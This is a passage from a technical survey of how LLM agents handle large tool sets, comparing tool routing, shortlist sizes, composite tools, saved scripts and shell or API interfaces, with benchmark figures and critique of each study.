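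Both results assume that someone supplies working options. Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, studied programs that also learn the options. They found an advantage when the number of options times the decisions per task is far below the number of single actions times the steps per task. For the office assistant, these products would be 10 × 4 = 40 and 200 × 12 = 2,400.

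But their proof also requires that the best way to do each part alone is the best way to do it within the whole task. In their taxi example, the best route between two places is the same whether or not a passenger has to be dropped off afterward. Office work often doesn't meet this requirement. A calendar sub-agent might book the earliest free slot, which is sensible on its own but leaves no time to prepare the agenda.

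### What carries over to prompted planners

The mathematics of regret describes a program that improves through repeated attempts. A planner that runs on instructions alone normally starts each task with the same abilities, so making fewer decisions does not help it learn faster. It does give the planner fewer chances to be wrong, as the arithmetic above shows. Huang and colleagues train their planner, so their case is closer to the theory than an ordinary application that calls a model that has already been trained.

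In reinforcement learning, hierarchy can also help a program explore during training, a benefit that doesn't carry over to prompted planners. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained a two-level program on NetHack, a dungeon game that takes a very long time to finish. It outperformed the single-level programs, but changing how heavily the upper level weighted distant rewards hardly affected the results. They attribute the gain to better exploration rather than better long-term reasoning.

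The options framework also has no term for errors in the hand-off from a sub-agent to the planner. When an option ends, the program sees the actual state of its environment and chooses its next option from there, whereas a planner sees what the sub-agent wrote. The regret formula would therefore underestimate the risk of delegation, even if every sub-agent did its job perfectly.

A tool hierarchy also loses plans that its higher-level tools cannot express, especially if they are composite tools, which follow a fixed sequence. Suppose a composite calendar tool finds a time, creates the meeting and reserves a room. The planner makes one decision instead of three, so it has fewer chances to err if the tool's code always works. But if the customer wants to meet online, the planner cannot skip the room, however well it reasons, unless the original tools are still available. Keeping them would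 restore those plans but give the planner more tools to choose from again. A sub-agent that takes instructions in plain language is more flexible, because the planner can ask it to leave out the room, but it has to make the calls itself and can get them wrong.

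## Showing the planner fewer tools at a time

Tool routing shortens the planner's list of tools, but the planner still makes every call and reads every raw result. Routing systems differ in how they pick the short list and in whether the planner can get another list when the tool it needs is missing.

As with choosing a group, giving the planner a short list can lower overall accuracy if the list sometimes leaves out the right tool. If the office assistant picks correctly from all 200 tools 97% of the time, a search that finds the right tool 95% of the time lowers its accuracy, even if the planner always chooses correctly from the short list.

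### Sorting the tools in advance

A category tree is the simplest form of routing. ToolBench, the benchmark of real web services, has 16,464 functions from RapidAPI, an online marketplace that sorts them by category and then by product. AnyTool, a 2024 system, routes requests through a tree of this kind. If the tree had three levels with the same number of branches at each, a planner would read about 75 entries instead of 16,464, but it would have to choose correctly three times. If it chose correctly 97% of the time at each level, it would reach the right function 91% of the time.

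Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tool-Planner* that the marketplace's categories also do not follow what the functions do, since functions with different purposes share a category and functions with the same purpose are in different ones. They therefore made their own groups, which they call toolkits. A language model wrote a short explanation of each function, and a second model turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the functions into toolkits.

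Their planner reads one description per toolkit and writes its plan as a chain of toolkits. At each step it calls any function in that toolkit. If the call fails, it tries another function from the same toolkit, so similar tools, which cause errors in a flat list, serve as backups. It writes a new plan only when every function in the toolkit has failed.

The spares only work if the tools in a toolkit are interchangeable, which is probably true of three web search tools but not of two calendars. If `create_event` fails in the calendar for customer meetings and the planner tries the staff calendar instead, the call succeeds but the meeting ends up in the wrong place. The planner also retries only when a call visibly fails, so the spares don't help with calls that run but do the wrong thing.

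On APIBench, a test with 1,645 functions, GPT-4 completed 76.9% of tasks with Tool-Planner and 70.3% with the best competing method, which backtracks to a different plan after an error. On ToolBench the gain was 8.8 points. Tool-Planner differs from the competing methods in both its grouping and its retry rule, so the gains may come more from having spare tools to try after an error than from the shorter list.

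Toolsets that use the Model Context Protocol already have an upper level, because every tool belongs to a server. In *NetMCP*, Li, Du and Huang (2025) rank the servers by how well their descriptions match the request, keep the best few, and then rank the tools on those servers. They tested this in a small simulation with 15 servers, five of which offered web search, and every request needed a web search.

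When the router matched the user's own words against the descriptions, it chose a web search server only about 20% of the time. For example, a question about who founded the first luxury goods company could lead to a LinkedIn tool because of the word "company". When a language model first rewrote each request as a description of the tool it needed, such as "a websearch tool", the router chose correctly up to 90% of the time. Both versions went through the same two levels, so the improvement came entirely from the wording of the query.

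NetMCP's router also makes the final choice of tool, and the language model only fills in the arguments, so the planner cannot correct a bad choice. In a scenario where some servers were slow or down, the router that considered only descriptions kept choosing its top-ranked server, and more than 90% of its requests failed. Adding each server's recent response times to the ranking cut failures to zero and changed the share of correct choices by at most 1.5 percentage points. A planner that saw all five search tools would not know in advance which server was down, but it could read the error message and try another.

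### Letting the planner search a catalogue

In a search-and-load design, the planner starts with almost no tools except a search function. It describes the tools it needs, reads the search results and loads the ones it selects. Anthropic's tool search works similarly. In *Dynamic ReAct*, Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues (2025) tried two simpler designs before this one and two more elaborate ones after it.

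| Design | How tools reach the planner | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the user's message | Software searches once and loads the top results | Misses tools when a request spans several products |
| Planner writes the search | The planner sends one query per action, and software loads all the results | Loads ten or more tools per search, many of them useless |
| Search and load | The planner searches, then loads only the results it picks | At least two extra calls |
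| Products first | The planner searches for products, then for tools within them, then loads | A further extra call for little gain in accuracy |
| Fixed set of four tools | The planner looks up each tool's schema and runs it through a general-purpose "call" tool | Works worse in long conversations |

One test request was to monitor Twitter mentions and messages and put a priority list in Google Sheets. Using the user's message as the search query returned only Twitter tools. In the search-and-load design, the planner split the request into two queries and loaded four tools, two for each product. The search function accepts several queries at once, finds 20 candidates for each, removes duplicates and keeps at most five per product. The planner usually loads fewer than five tools.

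The search for products added little because the planner could put a product's name in an ordinary query and get the same tools. Listing product names in the planner's instructions led the agent to load tools it didn't need. For example, when a user asked for a table comparing project management software, the agent loaded tools for Airtable and Coda, which store tables, although the user had not asked to export anything. Gaurav and colleagues removed the list.

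The four tool definitions in their last design never change, so prompt caching works well. But they found that models use tools best when the definitions are directly in their context, and that agents became less reliable at looking up and running tools indirectly as conversations grew longer.

They recommend search and load, and state that it loads up to half as many tools without lowering the rate of completed tasks, but they report no completion rates. Their only evidence is worked examples and scores for the search engine, which are not enough to rank the five designs by how often they finish a task.

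If the office assistant's planner knows at the start that it needs all four products, it can search for them with four queries in one call, so search and load adds two calls to the original 12. If it searches each time it reaches a new product, it makes eight extra calls. Loading only the 12 definitions it needs takes 6,000 tokens, at 500 tokens each, compared with 100,000 for the full list.

### Routing against the full list

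Li, who found that accuracy with flat lists fell to about 20% at 200 skills, also tested routing. The libraries in this experiment had 12 to 120 skills in groups of three near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers". Li compared a flat version, in which the model chose from the whole library, with routed versions, in which it first chose a group or a domain and then a skill within it.

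With 60 or more skills, GPT-4o-mini was right about 45% of the time with the flat list and 83% to 85% of the time with routing. Routing raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 63% to about 72%. Li compared grouping skills by domain with grouping similar skills together, but the two methods produced nearly the same groups in these libraries and scored about the same.

These gains are large, but the test favored routing. The groups were clearly distinct, so the first choice was easy, whereas a real catalogue might have two calendars or several products that can all search for a contact. The skills within a group were so similar that choosing the "wrong" one would often have done no harm. The weaker model also did better than the stronger one with routing, which is hard to explain if the score measures skill at telling tools apart. Each model may have had its own habit for choosing among near-identical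 skills.

Gains were smaller with newer models and more realistic tasks. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) picks the short list of tools from records of past runs. It stores the call sequences of successful runs as a tree. Each node represents the calls an agent has made since the user's last message, and its branches are the tools that agents called next in past runs. Each branch also stores an average embedding of the conversations in which agents took it.

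To rank the branches, TRACER computes

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{T}\left[(1-w)\,L(t) + w\,P(t)\right].$$

$P(t)$ reflects how often past runs called tool $t$ at this point, and $L(t)$ reflects how similar the current conversation is to the conversations in those runs. A small trained component sets the weight $w$ and the scaling factor $T$ at each step. On the main benchmark, $w$ averaged about 0.02, so the ranking depended almost entirely on conversation similarity. If no past run contains the current sequence, or if no branch stands out, TRACER searches the tool descriptions instead.

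The main benchmark combines retail and telecom customer service and has 128 tools, many of them deliberately easy to confuse. At each step, the model chose a tool, and the experimenters then continued with the correct call regardless of its choice, so mistakes could not build up. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 57.2% of the time with all 128 tools and 61.9% with TRACER's five. Using five tools also cut the prompt from 14,200 tokens per step to 2,800.

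The next table shows the same comparison on four benchmarks. For the last column, Kher and colleagues added three widely used tools to every short list.

| Benchmark | Tools | Full list | Five from description search | Five from TRACER | TRACER's five plus three common tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail and telecom | 128 | 57.2% | 27.7% | 61.9% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated functions (BFCL v3) | 128 | 61.6% | 56.4% | 68.4% | 65.4% |
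| API-Bank | 21 | 82.4% | 72.7% | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| Banking | 103 | 55.0% | 9.5% | 45.7% | 51.6% |

Searching by description did worse than the full list on all four. Even with 30 tools on the retail and telecom benchmark, it reached only 50%. These results probably understate how well search can work, because the query was the whole conversation so far, whereas the planner in a search-and-load design writes its own short query. But a short list helps only if it contains the right tools, and a weak search can reduce accuracy far more than a long list does.

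TRACER may beat the full list because its list is shorter, because it uses information from past runs that the model with the full list never had, or both. Length matters even when the ranking stays the same. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the retail and telecom benchmark fell from 61.9% with five tools to 59.0% with ten, although the longer list was at least as likely to include the right tool. Accuracy was still 59.0% with 30 tools and was 57.5% with the full list in the same comparison, so most of the gain disappeared between five and ten tools.

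Much of the improvement came on steps that needed a specific tool rather than a general one. On 315 steps, the correct tool was one of five specific ones, such as `split_order_shipment` or `add_gift_message`. GPT-5.4 called the general `get_order_details` instead on 36% of these steps with the full list and on 16% with TRACER. In another case, a customer asked only for a prepaid return label. With the full list, the model tried to start the return, which it could not have undone. TRACER's short list left out the tool for starting returns, and the model chose `get_return_label`.

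The result was the opposite on the banking benchmark. Two general-purpose tools account for half of all its calls, and they can follow almost any call, so past sequences don't reliably predict when the agent needs them. On 43% of steps, the current sequence did not appear in the records. Adding three always-visible tools recovered most of the loss for GPT-5.4. With ten tools plus those three, the model was better at unlocking a sensitive tool before using it (25% against 15%) but much worse at simple lookups (39% against 72%).

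Kher and colleagues report that TRACER beats the full tool list in 21 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. For each combination, they count whichever version of TRACER did better, with or without the three common tools. The plain version with five tools wins in 19 of the 24 and loses on banking with all four models. A developer who has to choose one version in advance can expect a somewhat worse record than 21 of 24.

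The 80% cut in tokens may also not save money when the provider caches prompts. TRACER changes the list of tools from step to step, so the provider cannot reuse a cached list as it can when the full list stays the same. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the full list's 14,200 tokens cost about as much as 1,400 new ones, half the cost of TRACER's 2,800. A short list that the planner loads once and keeps avoids this problem.

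### How many tools to show

A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right tool, but it also gives the planner more wrong tools to choose from. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* They pooled 370 functions from a common function-calling test and ranked them by keyword match for each of 120 requests. The model saw the top one, the top five, or a number that varied with the request, and had to pick exactly one tool.

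A small program, trained by trial and error, chose how many tools to show each time. It went down the ranked list and decided after each tool whether to stop. Its reward was based on the measure in bits that Repantis and colleagues had introduced in *The 99% Success Paradox*. If a list of $K$ tools out of $N$ included the right one, the reward was $\log_2(N/K)$, and otherwise it was zero. With 370 tools, the reward for a list that includes the right tool is 8.5 bits if the list has one tool, 6.2 if it has five and 2.9 if it has 50.

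| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Model picks it when it is there | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The third column supports the premise that longer lists make choices worse, and the effect appears with as few as five tools. A small part of the gap between 93.1% and 87.1% exists because the list of five also includes the right tool on harder requests, where any model would make more mistakes. The results for each group imply that the shorter lists would score about 92% on the same mix of requests, so most of the gap remains. Some of the errors may be harmless, as in the ToolACE test. The pool contains both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and only one counts as correct.

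Yet the fixed list of five tools had the best overall score, by about two requests in 120. The difference is clearer on the 23 requests where keyword matching ranked the right tool second to fifth. The fixed list always included that tool, and the model picked it 61% of the time. The varying lists included it 62% of the time, and the model picked it in 77% of those cases, or 48% overall. Rewarding short lists does not match the goal of getting the correct tool call, and Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed length can include the right tool more often.

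The quality of the search matters more than the exact number of tools shown. Ranking the same 370 functions by embeddings instead of keywords put the right one in the top five 97.5% of the time. On another benchmark, where tools had names such as `reflect_notes` for requests about time dilation, keyword matching put the right tool first in only a third of cases. With a search that weak, the program trained to choose the length of the list for each request showed 81 of 100 tools on average, which is close to showing everything.

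Repantis and colleagues did not test the model with all 370 functions, so their results only compare short lists with each other. The forced choice also makes short lists look worse than they would be in practice, where a planner that finds nothing suitable could search again.

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 95 everyday tasks and lets them search a catalogue of 527 tools on 70 real servers as often as they like. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64% of the tasks when each search returned one tool, and 79% when each search returned either five or ten. Mo and colleagues infer from the plateau that the search engine rarely ranked a useful tool between sixth and tenth.

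Whole tasks seem to need longer lists than single choices do. When Kher and colleagues let GPT-5.4 continue from its own calls, mistakes included, five tools were no longer enough. The best results came with 20 tools out of 46, and with 30 out of both 91 and 128, but the gains over the full list were only 2.3, 1.2 and 0.1 points. With 30 of 128 tools, the model completed 58.3% of tasks, against 58.2% with the full list, and its prompts were 61% shorter. Shorter lists did worse than the full list in 8 of the 12 combinations of list length and catalogue size they tried.

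The smaller GPT-5.4-mini gained 14 to 15 points on the 128-tool catalogue at every list length. The weaker model also benefited more from routing in Li's experiment. If this pattern holds, routing will improve accuracy less as models improve, but it will still save context space.

### When the right tool is missing

A planner cannot call a tool that routing has hidden from it, and with TRACER one such miss often leads to more. If the model makes a different call because the right tool is not on the list, the sequence of calls no longer matches any past run, and TRACER has to fall back on its weak search of the tool descriptions. On the 128-tool benchmark, TRACER fell back on this search on about 13% of steps with a correct history and on 37% when GPT-5.4 continued from its own calls. Routing errors can therefore accumulate in addition to the planner's own mistakes.

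Mo and colleagues had people sort the 48 failed runs of their two best models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, by cause. In nearly half, the agent wrote a suitable query but the search engine did not return the right tool. For example, one task was to convert a YouTube video to MP3. The catalogue had a YouTube tool that could do this, but it was described as extracting audio tracks, and the search did not match it to the query.

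The way their search combines the two levels may contribute to these misses. It scores each tool by

$$s_{\text{server}} \times s_{\text{tool}} \times \max(s_{\text{server}}, s_{\text{tool}}),$$

where the two values measure how well the query matches the descriptions of the server and the tool. A tool that matches at 0.9 on a server that matches at only 0.3 scores 0.24. A tool that matches at 0.7 on a server that also matches at 0.7 scores 0.34 and ranks higher. A very suitable tool can therefore lose its place because its server has a vague description.

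Other failures began with the agent's search query. An agent asked to summarize the day's news and save it as a PDF might search for one tool that does both, when the catalogue has separate tools for news and PDFs. Mo and colleagues note that agents often did not change their queries after seeing poor results. LiveMCPBench has no version in which the planner sees all 527 tools, so its results show where routed agents fail but not whether a flat design would have failed less.

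If a search misses the needed tools, the planner can search again. Suppose the office assistant makes one search for each of its four products, and each search finds the needed tools 90% of the time. All four searches succeed only 66% of the time. If the planner notices 80% of the misses and a second search succeeds half the time, the planner finds each product's tools 94% of the time and all four sets 78% of the time. Each second search adds at least two calls, one to search and one to load the tools.

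The evidence is mixed on whether models that search more complete more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model on LiveMCPBench, searched three times per task on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro searched 1.4 times and completed 41% of the tasks. But GPT-5 searched almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and completed 53%, and Claude Opus 4 searched more than four times per task and completed 71%. Better models may search more because they can detect what is missing. If so, prompting a weaker model to search more would not have the same effect.

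Developers can also improve the descriptions that the search engine reads. Gaurav and colleagues had a language model add likely uses to each tool's description. This raised top-five accuracy from 48% to 60% with one embedding model but left it at 56% with another, so the benefit depends on the embedding model. Adding keyword matching to the better combination raised top-ten accuracy from 68% to 72% but lowered top-five accuracy to 56%, because it promoted tools that only shared a word with the query. Even the best of these searches fails to find a suitable tool too often for a 12-call task, unless the planner recovers by searching again.

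Keeping a few common tools always visible avoids some searches. When asked about technology companies' latest earnings calls, Gaurav and colleagues' agent wrote six searches for financial data tools. Once a general web search tool was always available, the agent used that instead. In Kher and colleagues' tests with ten tools on the list, adding the three common ones raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on banking by 5.8 points. It lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on the retail and telecom benchmark and by 2.5 on the unrelated functions, because the extra tools were mostly distractors on both. A developer can check in advance whether common tools are likely to help by measuring the share of all calls that go to a few general tools.

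The most direct remedy is to show the planner every tool when routing is likely to fail. TRACER can detect when a sequence is missing from its records. Kher and colleagues estimate that showing every tool on those steps alone would raise accuracy there by 38 points on average and keep 84% of the token savings, but they have not yet run this version. The catalogue must also be small enough to show in full, which rules out Cloudflare's 2,594 operations but not the office assistant's 200 tools.

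TRACER needs a record of successful runs before it can start, and a newly connected product has none. A developer who adds an eleventh product to the office assistant would first have to collect those runs another way, such as by showing the planner the full list of tools or searching the tool descriptions.

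## Combining several calls into one tool

Unlike tool routing, composite tools shorten the sequence of calls. With one composite per product, the office assistant makes four calls instead of 12. If it gets each call right 97% of the time and the composites' code never fails, it completes the task 89% of the time, compared with 69% in the flat design. Because each composite replaces three calls, the assistant still does better than in the flat design as long as the composites' code works more than about 94% of the time (0.97 × 0.97). If the code works 95% of the time, the assistant completes the task 72% of the time.

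These figures assume that calling a composite is no harder than calling an ordinary tool, which may be optimistic. The planner has to supply the arguments for all three steps before it has seen any results. The calendar composite must also pick the meeting time by a fixed rule, such as taking the earliest free slot.

### Finding repeated sequences in past runs

Developers can write composites by hand, but software can also find candidates in records of past runs. Biswal, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSM*, did this for an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. The agent often began by reading a file of background knowledge and then the structure of the database, using a separate step for each. Their method merges a sequence of tools $t_1, \dots, t_k$ into one if

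$$\frac{f(t_1, \dots, t_k)}{N} \geq \tau,$$

where $f$ counts the past trajectories that contain the sequence, $N$ is the total number of trajectories, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer sets. It merges only tools from the same phase of work, such as exploring the data or checking the answer. It leaves out tools that the agent uses in several phases, and it caps the length of a composite. A language model then writes a name and description for the new tool. The two reading steps became `local_exploration`.

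Biswal and colleagues compared the agent with and without composites on 75 questions from Spider 2.0, a benchmark built on large company databases.

| Average per question | With composites | Without composites |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Input tokens | 352,000 | 398,000 |
| Time | 252 seconds | 524 seconds |
| Correct answers | 52.0% | 16.2% |

Composites cut the number of steps by 23%. Biswal and colleagues attribute the jump in accuracy to the step limit, since an agent that spends fewer steps exploring is less likely to run out before it answers. That may not be the full explanation, because without composites the agent did worse than an ordinary coding agent with none of the system's special features, which answered 24.7% of the full benchmark's 547 questions correctly. Removing the system's other main feature, which lets the agent read stored records of similar questions,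 lowered accuracy almost as far, to 17.3%. Each feature seems to depend on the other, so the test doesn't show how much composites would add to a different agent.

On the full benchmark, the complete system took 16.4 steps, compared with 18.1 for the ordinary coding agent, and answered 44.8% of questions correctly. However, it processed about 300,000 input tokens per question, compared with 200,000 for the ordinary agent. The stored records it reads probably account for much of the increase.

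### Letting the agent save its own scripts

An agent can also build composite tools while it works. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents extra tools for saving, listing, reading and running scripts. After solving part of a task call by call, an agent can write a script that makes the same calls and takes the details that vary as arguments. The system rejects scripts that have syntax errors or return mostly empty or unknown values.

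The benchmark's 126 tasks are repetitive by design. Each requires the same three to five calls on every one of three to five items, as in analyzing the commit history of five code repositories. The table compares each model's results with and without saved scripts. A turn is one round of the tool-calling loop.

| Model | Change in tokens | Change in turns | Change in tool calls | Success without scripts | Success with scripts |
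|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −79% | −52% | −54% | 87% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −71% | −33% | −36% | 94% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −54% | +13% | −41% | 86% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −49% | −18% | −23% | 60% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | −42% | +24% | −29% | 44% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7 | −39% | −4% | −21% | 72% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −30% | +10% | −12% | 71% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | −11% | −6% | −7% | 93% | 94% |

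Token use fell for every model, mainly because intermediate results stay inside the script. Three models needed more turns because they used some to choose and check scripts. Success rose most for models in the middle of the range. GLM-4.7 completed 17 more tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed two more, which could be chance.

The efficiency figures cover only tasks that a model completed both with and without scripts, so they leave out effort wasted on scripts in tasks that failed. The repetition in the tasks also favors saving scripts, and agents ran each saved script three to five times on average. The office assistant's contract-renewal task repeats nothing, so a script written during the first meeting request would save effort only when the user makes another such request.

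Scripts can carry over to new tasks. When Gemini 3 Pro received scripts it had written for easy tasks, it solved 19 of the 21 hard versions, up from 16, and used 41% fewer tokens. Token use also depends on which model wrote the script. Chen and colleagues had four models run each other's scripts on eight hard tasks. Claude's scripts reduced token use by 54% to 81%, whichever model ran them. With MiniMax's scripts, the change ranged from an 18% reduction to a 48% increase.

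GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79% when saved scripts could call other scripts, below the 87% it reached with no saved scripts. In one failure, a script that fetched information about a dog breed returned empty fields for rare breeds. A second script expected text in those fields and crashed, which also crashed a third script that was compiling an encyclopedia from the second script's results. Errors accumulate inside nested code much as they do over a sequence of calls, but the planner sees only the final crash.

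### When composites crowd the list

If the office assistant keeps its 200 original tools for unusual cases, adding four composite tools brings its list to 204. Each composite also resembles the tools it combines, so the planner can easily confuse them.

Automatic merging can produce many such near-duplicates. A sequence of $m$ calls contains $m(m-1)/2$ stretches of two or more consecutive calls, and each could become a composite. Three calls allow three composites, and 12 allow 66. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CIPO*, give the example of an agent that repeatedly searches for a file, reads it and extracts an answer. The full sequence and its shorter parts may all occur often enough to be merged, and the planner then has to choose between several versions of one routine. When they loosened the rules for merging, both the number of composites and the overlap between them grew quickly.

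Their solution is to limit the number of merges to 50. They represent each call in a successful run by the tool's name and the names of its arguments, then repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighboring calls into a new unit, as some text-processing software does when it builds a vocabulary from frequent pairs of letters. A pair must occur at least three times to be merged, and no unit may contain more than six calls.

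Li and colleagues tried limits from 10 to 200 merges, and agents completed the most tasks with a limit of 50. Lower limits missed useful routines, and limits of 100 or 200 lowered the success rate. In a separate test, removing the limit lowered the success rate from 36.5% to 31.8%. Agents with the resulting larger library also combined fewer calls, saving 12.8% of their decisions, compared with 15.5% with the limit.

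### The utility problem in classical planning

Researchers had the same difficulty decades earlier with planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Some of these programs saved useful sequences as "macros" and treated each one as a single action. Suppose a program has 10 actions and needs a plan of 12 steps, so there are 10¹² sequences. A macro that replaces three steps with one leaves 10 steps with 11 options each, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ sequences, 39 times fewer. But if the macro doesn't help with the problem, the plan still takes 12 steps, now with 11 options each, which makes about three times as many sequences as before.

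Steven Minton, a computer scientist who studied planning programs that learn from experience, called this the utility problem in the 1980s. A program that saves everything it learns can become slower than one that learns nothing. Minton measured the value of a piece of saved knowledge as

$$\text{utility} = (\text{average savings} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average cost of checking whether it applies}.$$

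The program saves time only when the stored knowledge applies, but it spends time checking whenever it considers using that knowledge. Minton addressed this by estimating both amounts of time and discarding any knowledge that took more time to check than it saved.

Language model planners do not try out every possible sequence, so a useless composite does not slow them down in this way, but they read its definition at every step and may pick it by mistake. Suppose the office assistant's calendar composite saves two calls, each with a 3% chance of error. It prevents an average of 0.06 errors per use. If every task uses it, it reduces errors overall as long as it lowers accuracy on each of the remaining 10 calls by less than 0.6 percentage points. If only one task in ten uses it, the limit is about 0.05 points, which is too small for ordinary benchmarks to detect.

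Biswal and colleagues' threshold covers only one part of Minton's formula, the frequency of use. Li and colleagues' budget limits the total overhead, but their procedure does not estimate the overhead of each composite. A developer could come closer to Minton's remedy by testing the planner with and without a given composite, including on tasks that do not need it.

### Choosing between a composite and its parts

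Even in a small library, a composite is not always the better choice. Li and colleagues compared composites with single tools at points in a run where both were available. The composite led to a better result in 37% of cases and the single tool in 21%, with little difference in the rest. A single tool lets the planner see the result before it chooses the next step, while a composite may continue with steps that the result has made unnecessary.

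Many frequent sequences also require a decision partway through. A composite that lists the files in a folder and then reads one, for example, has to select which file to read. Li and colleagues therefore give such a composite an extra argument that tells it how to choose. If a step fails, the composite stops and returns the results so far, so the planner can continue with single tools. With a fixed sequence, a failure halfway through leaves the planner with nothing to work from.

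Li and colleagues also trained the planner to choose between composites and single tools. The model attempts a task, and the system finds the first step where the model could have used a composite instead of a single tool, or the reverse. The system restarts the run from that step with the other choice and lets the model finish. The choice that led to the better outcome earns a small extra reward. They trained two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and tested them on three benchmarks.

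| Training method | Tasks judged successful | Tasks that passed an automatic check | Decisions saved by composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, single tools only | 26.7% | 14.8% | none |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with composites | 29.3% | 17.7% | 8.8% |
| Training that compares the two choices | 36.5% | 25.2% | 15.5% |

A language model scored the results in the first column and also counted partly completed tasks as successes. The second column covers one benchmark, Toolathlon, and shows whether the task produced the required final state, so it is the better measure of success. Both columns give the same ranking, and in both, adding composites helped much less than training the model on when to use them.

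Composites may be harder for models without such training. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) describes a system that turns recurring agent behavior into fixed composites, and reports lower costs, shorter delays and higher success on two benchmarks. When Li and colleagues ran that system with their two small models, on all three benchmarks it completed fewer tasks than a plain agent with single tools. Stronger models may need less help. In Chen and colleagues' case studies, stronger models used saved scripts only where they were useful, while weaker ones tended to use them even when unnecessary.

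### Replacing many tools with one

A developer can instead replace a set of special tools with one general interface, such as a shell, which runs typed commands. The planner then writes the combination of operations it needs at each step, in effect creating a new composite tool each time, and the tool list stays short.

*We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, a much-cited example from the web-hosting company Vercel, describes an internal agent that answered employees' questions about company data. The agent had 17 tools, including ones for searching the catalogue, planning an analysis and checking query syntax. Vercel replaced them with two, one that runs shell commands and one that runs database queries.

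| | 17 tools | Two tools |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 275 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

The increase from 80% to 100% is a difference of one query out of five. The old agent's failed run took 100 steps, so its average over all five queries must have been at least 20, and the reported 12 presumably leaves that run out. Vercel also removed much of the agent's prompting and context management, so the number of tools was not the only change. It credits part of the success to well-organized files describing the data, and warns that a shell won't help a company whose data is badly documented.

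The database tool that Vercel kept may have mattered as much as the shell. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) compared interfaces on questions about a collection of GitHub issues. An agent that wrote database queries answered all of them correctly, while an agent with only a shell got 52.7% right, cost more than six times as much and took nine times as long. Some of the gap came from flaws in the test, because shell commands timed out on 68,000 files and five of the expected answers needed correcting. The gap narrowed after these problems were fixed, and the most reliable agent had both interfaces. It often ran a database query and then checked the answer by searching the files, which used about twice as many tokens as queries alone.

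### Terminal agents on business software

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, ran a much larger comparison, with 729 tasks on three business platforms. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which makes one of the platforms. One agent used the tools of publicly available MCP servers, a second used a web browser, and a third wrote its own requests to each platform's API from a terminal. For two of the models, they added a fourth agent with a single tool, `api_call`, that can send any request to the platform. The table shows overall success and average cost per task.

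| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal | One general request tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 73.5%, $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.2%, $0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | not tested |

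The MCP agents did badly mostly because their tools lacked the operations the tasks required. On ServiceNow, 210 of the 330 tasks needed an operation that none of the 83 tools offered. When asked to order an iPad, the agent found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket. Bechard and colleagues then looked only at the 444 tasks that all three types of agent could in principle complete. The MCP agents' success rate rose to between 52% and 60%, still below the terminal agents' 73% to 79%. Part of the remaining gap came from tools that accepted too few arguments. For example, a tool that creates an incident report may accept only a handful of fields when the platform accepts dozens.

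The number of tools explains little of this. The GitLab server had 81 tools and the ServiceNow server had 83, yet MCP agents completed 45% to 49% of tasks on GitLab and 12% to 19% on ServiceNow. The MCP agents came closest to the others on ERPNext, whose server has seven general tools for creating, reading and updating any type of record. Agents with a single request tool did about as well as agents with a terminal, at a much lower cost, so most of the terminal's advantage came from flexible access to the platform. Bechard and colleagues concede that a server with better coverage could narrow the gap. Their tasks are also simple, usually taking a few requests on one platform.

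General access also fails on some tasks. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, a feature that depends on the browser session. The terminal agents found the right address and the platform accepted the request, but nothing happened. They failed all 10 tasks of this kind, while the browser agents completed 95% of them.

Without special tools, the planner needs information about how the platform works, which it may have to look up. Access to official documentation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 4.7 points on ERPNext, where each page explains how to create and manage one type of record. It lowered the success rate by 6.3 points on ServiceNow, whose documentation is mainly for people using the web pages. Letting agents save notes between tasks cut the average cost of a ServiceNow task by 44% and raised the success rate by 3.4 points. The notes mostly recorded field names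 and pitfalls, since the procedure itself was often a single request. On a platform like this, a saved script could therefore be more useful for the knowledge it stores than for the calls it combines.

### Same abilities, different interfaces

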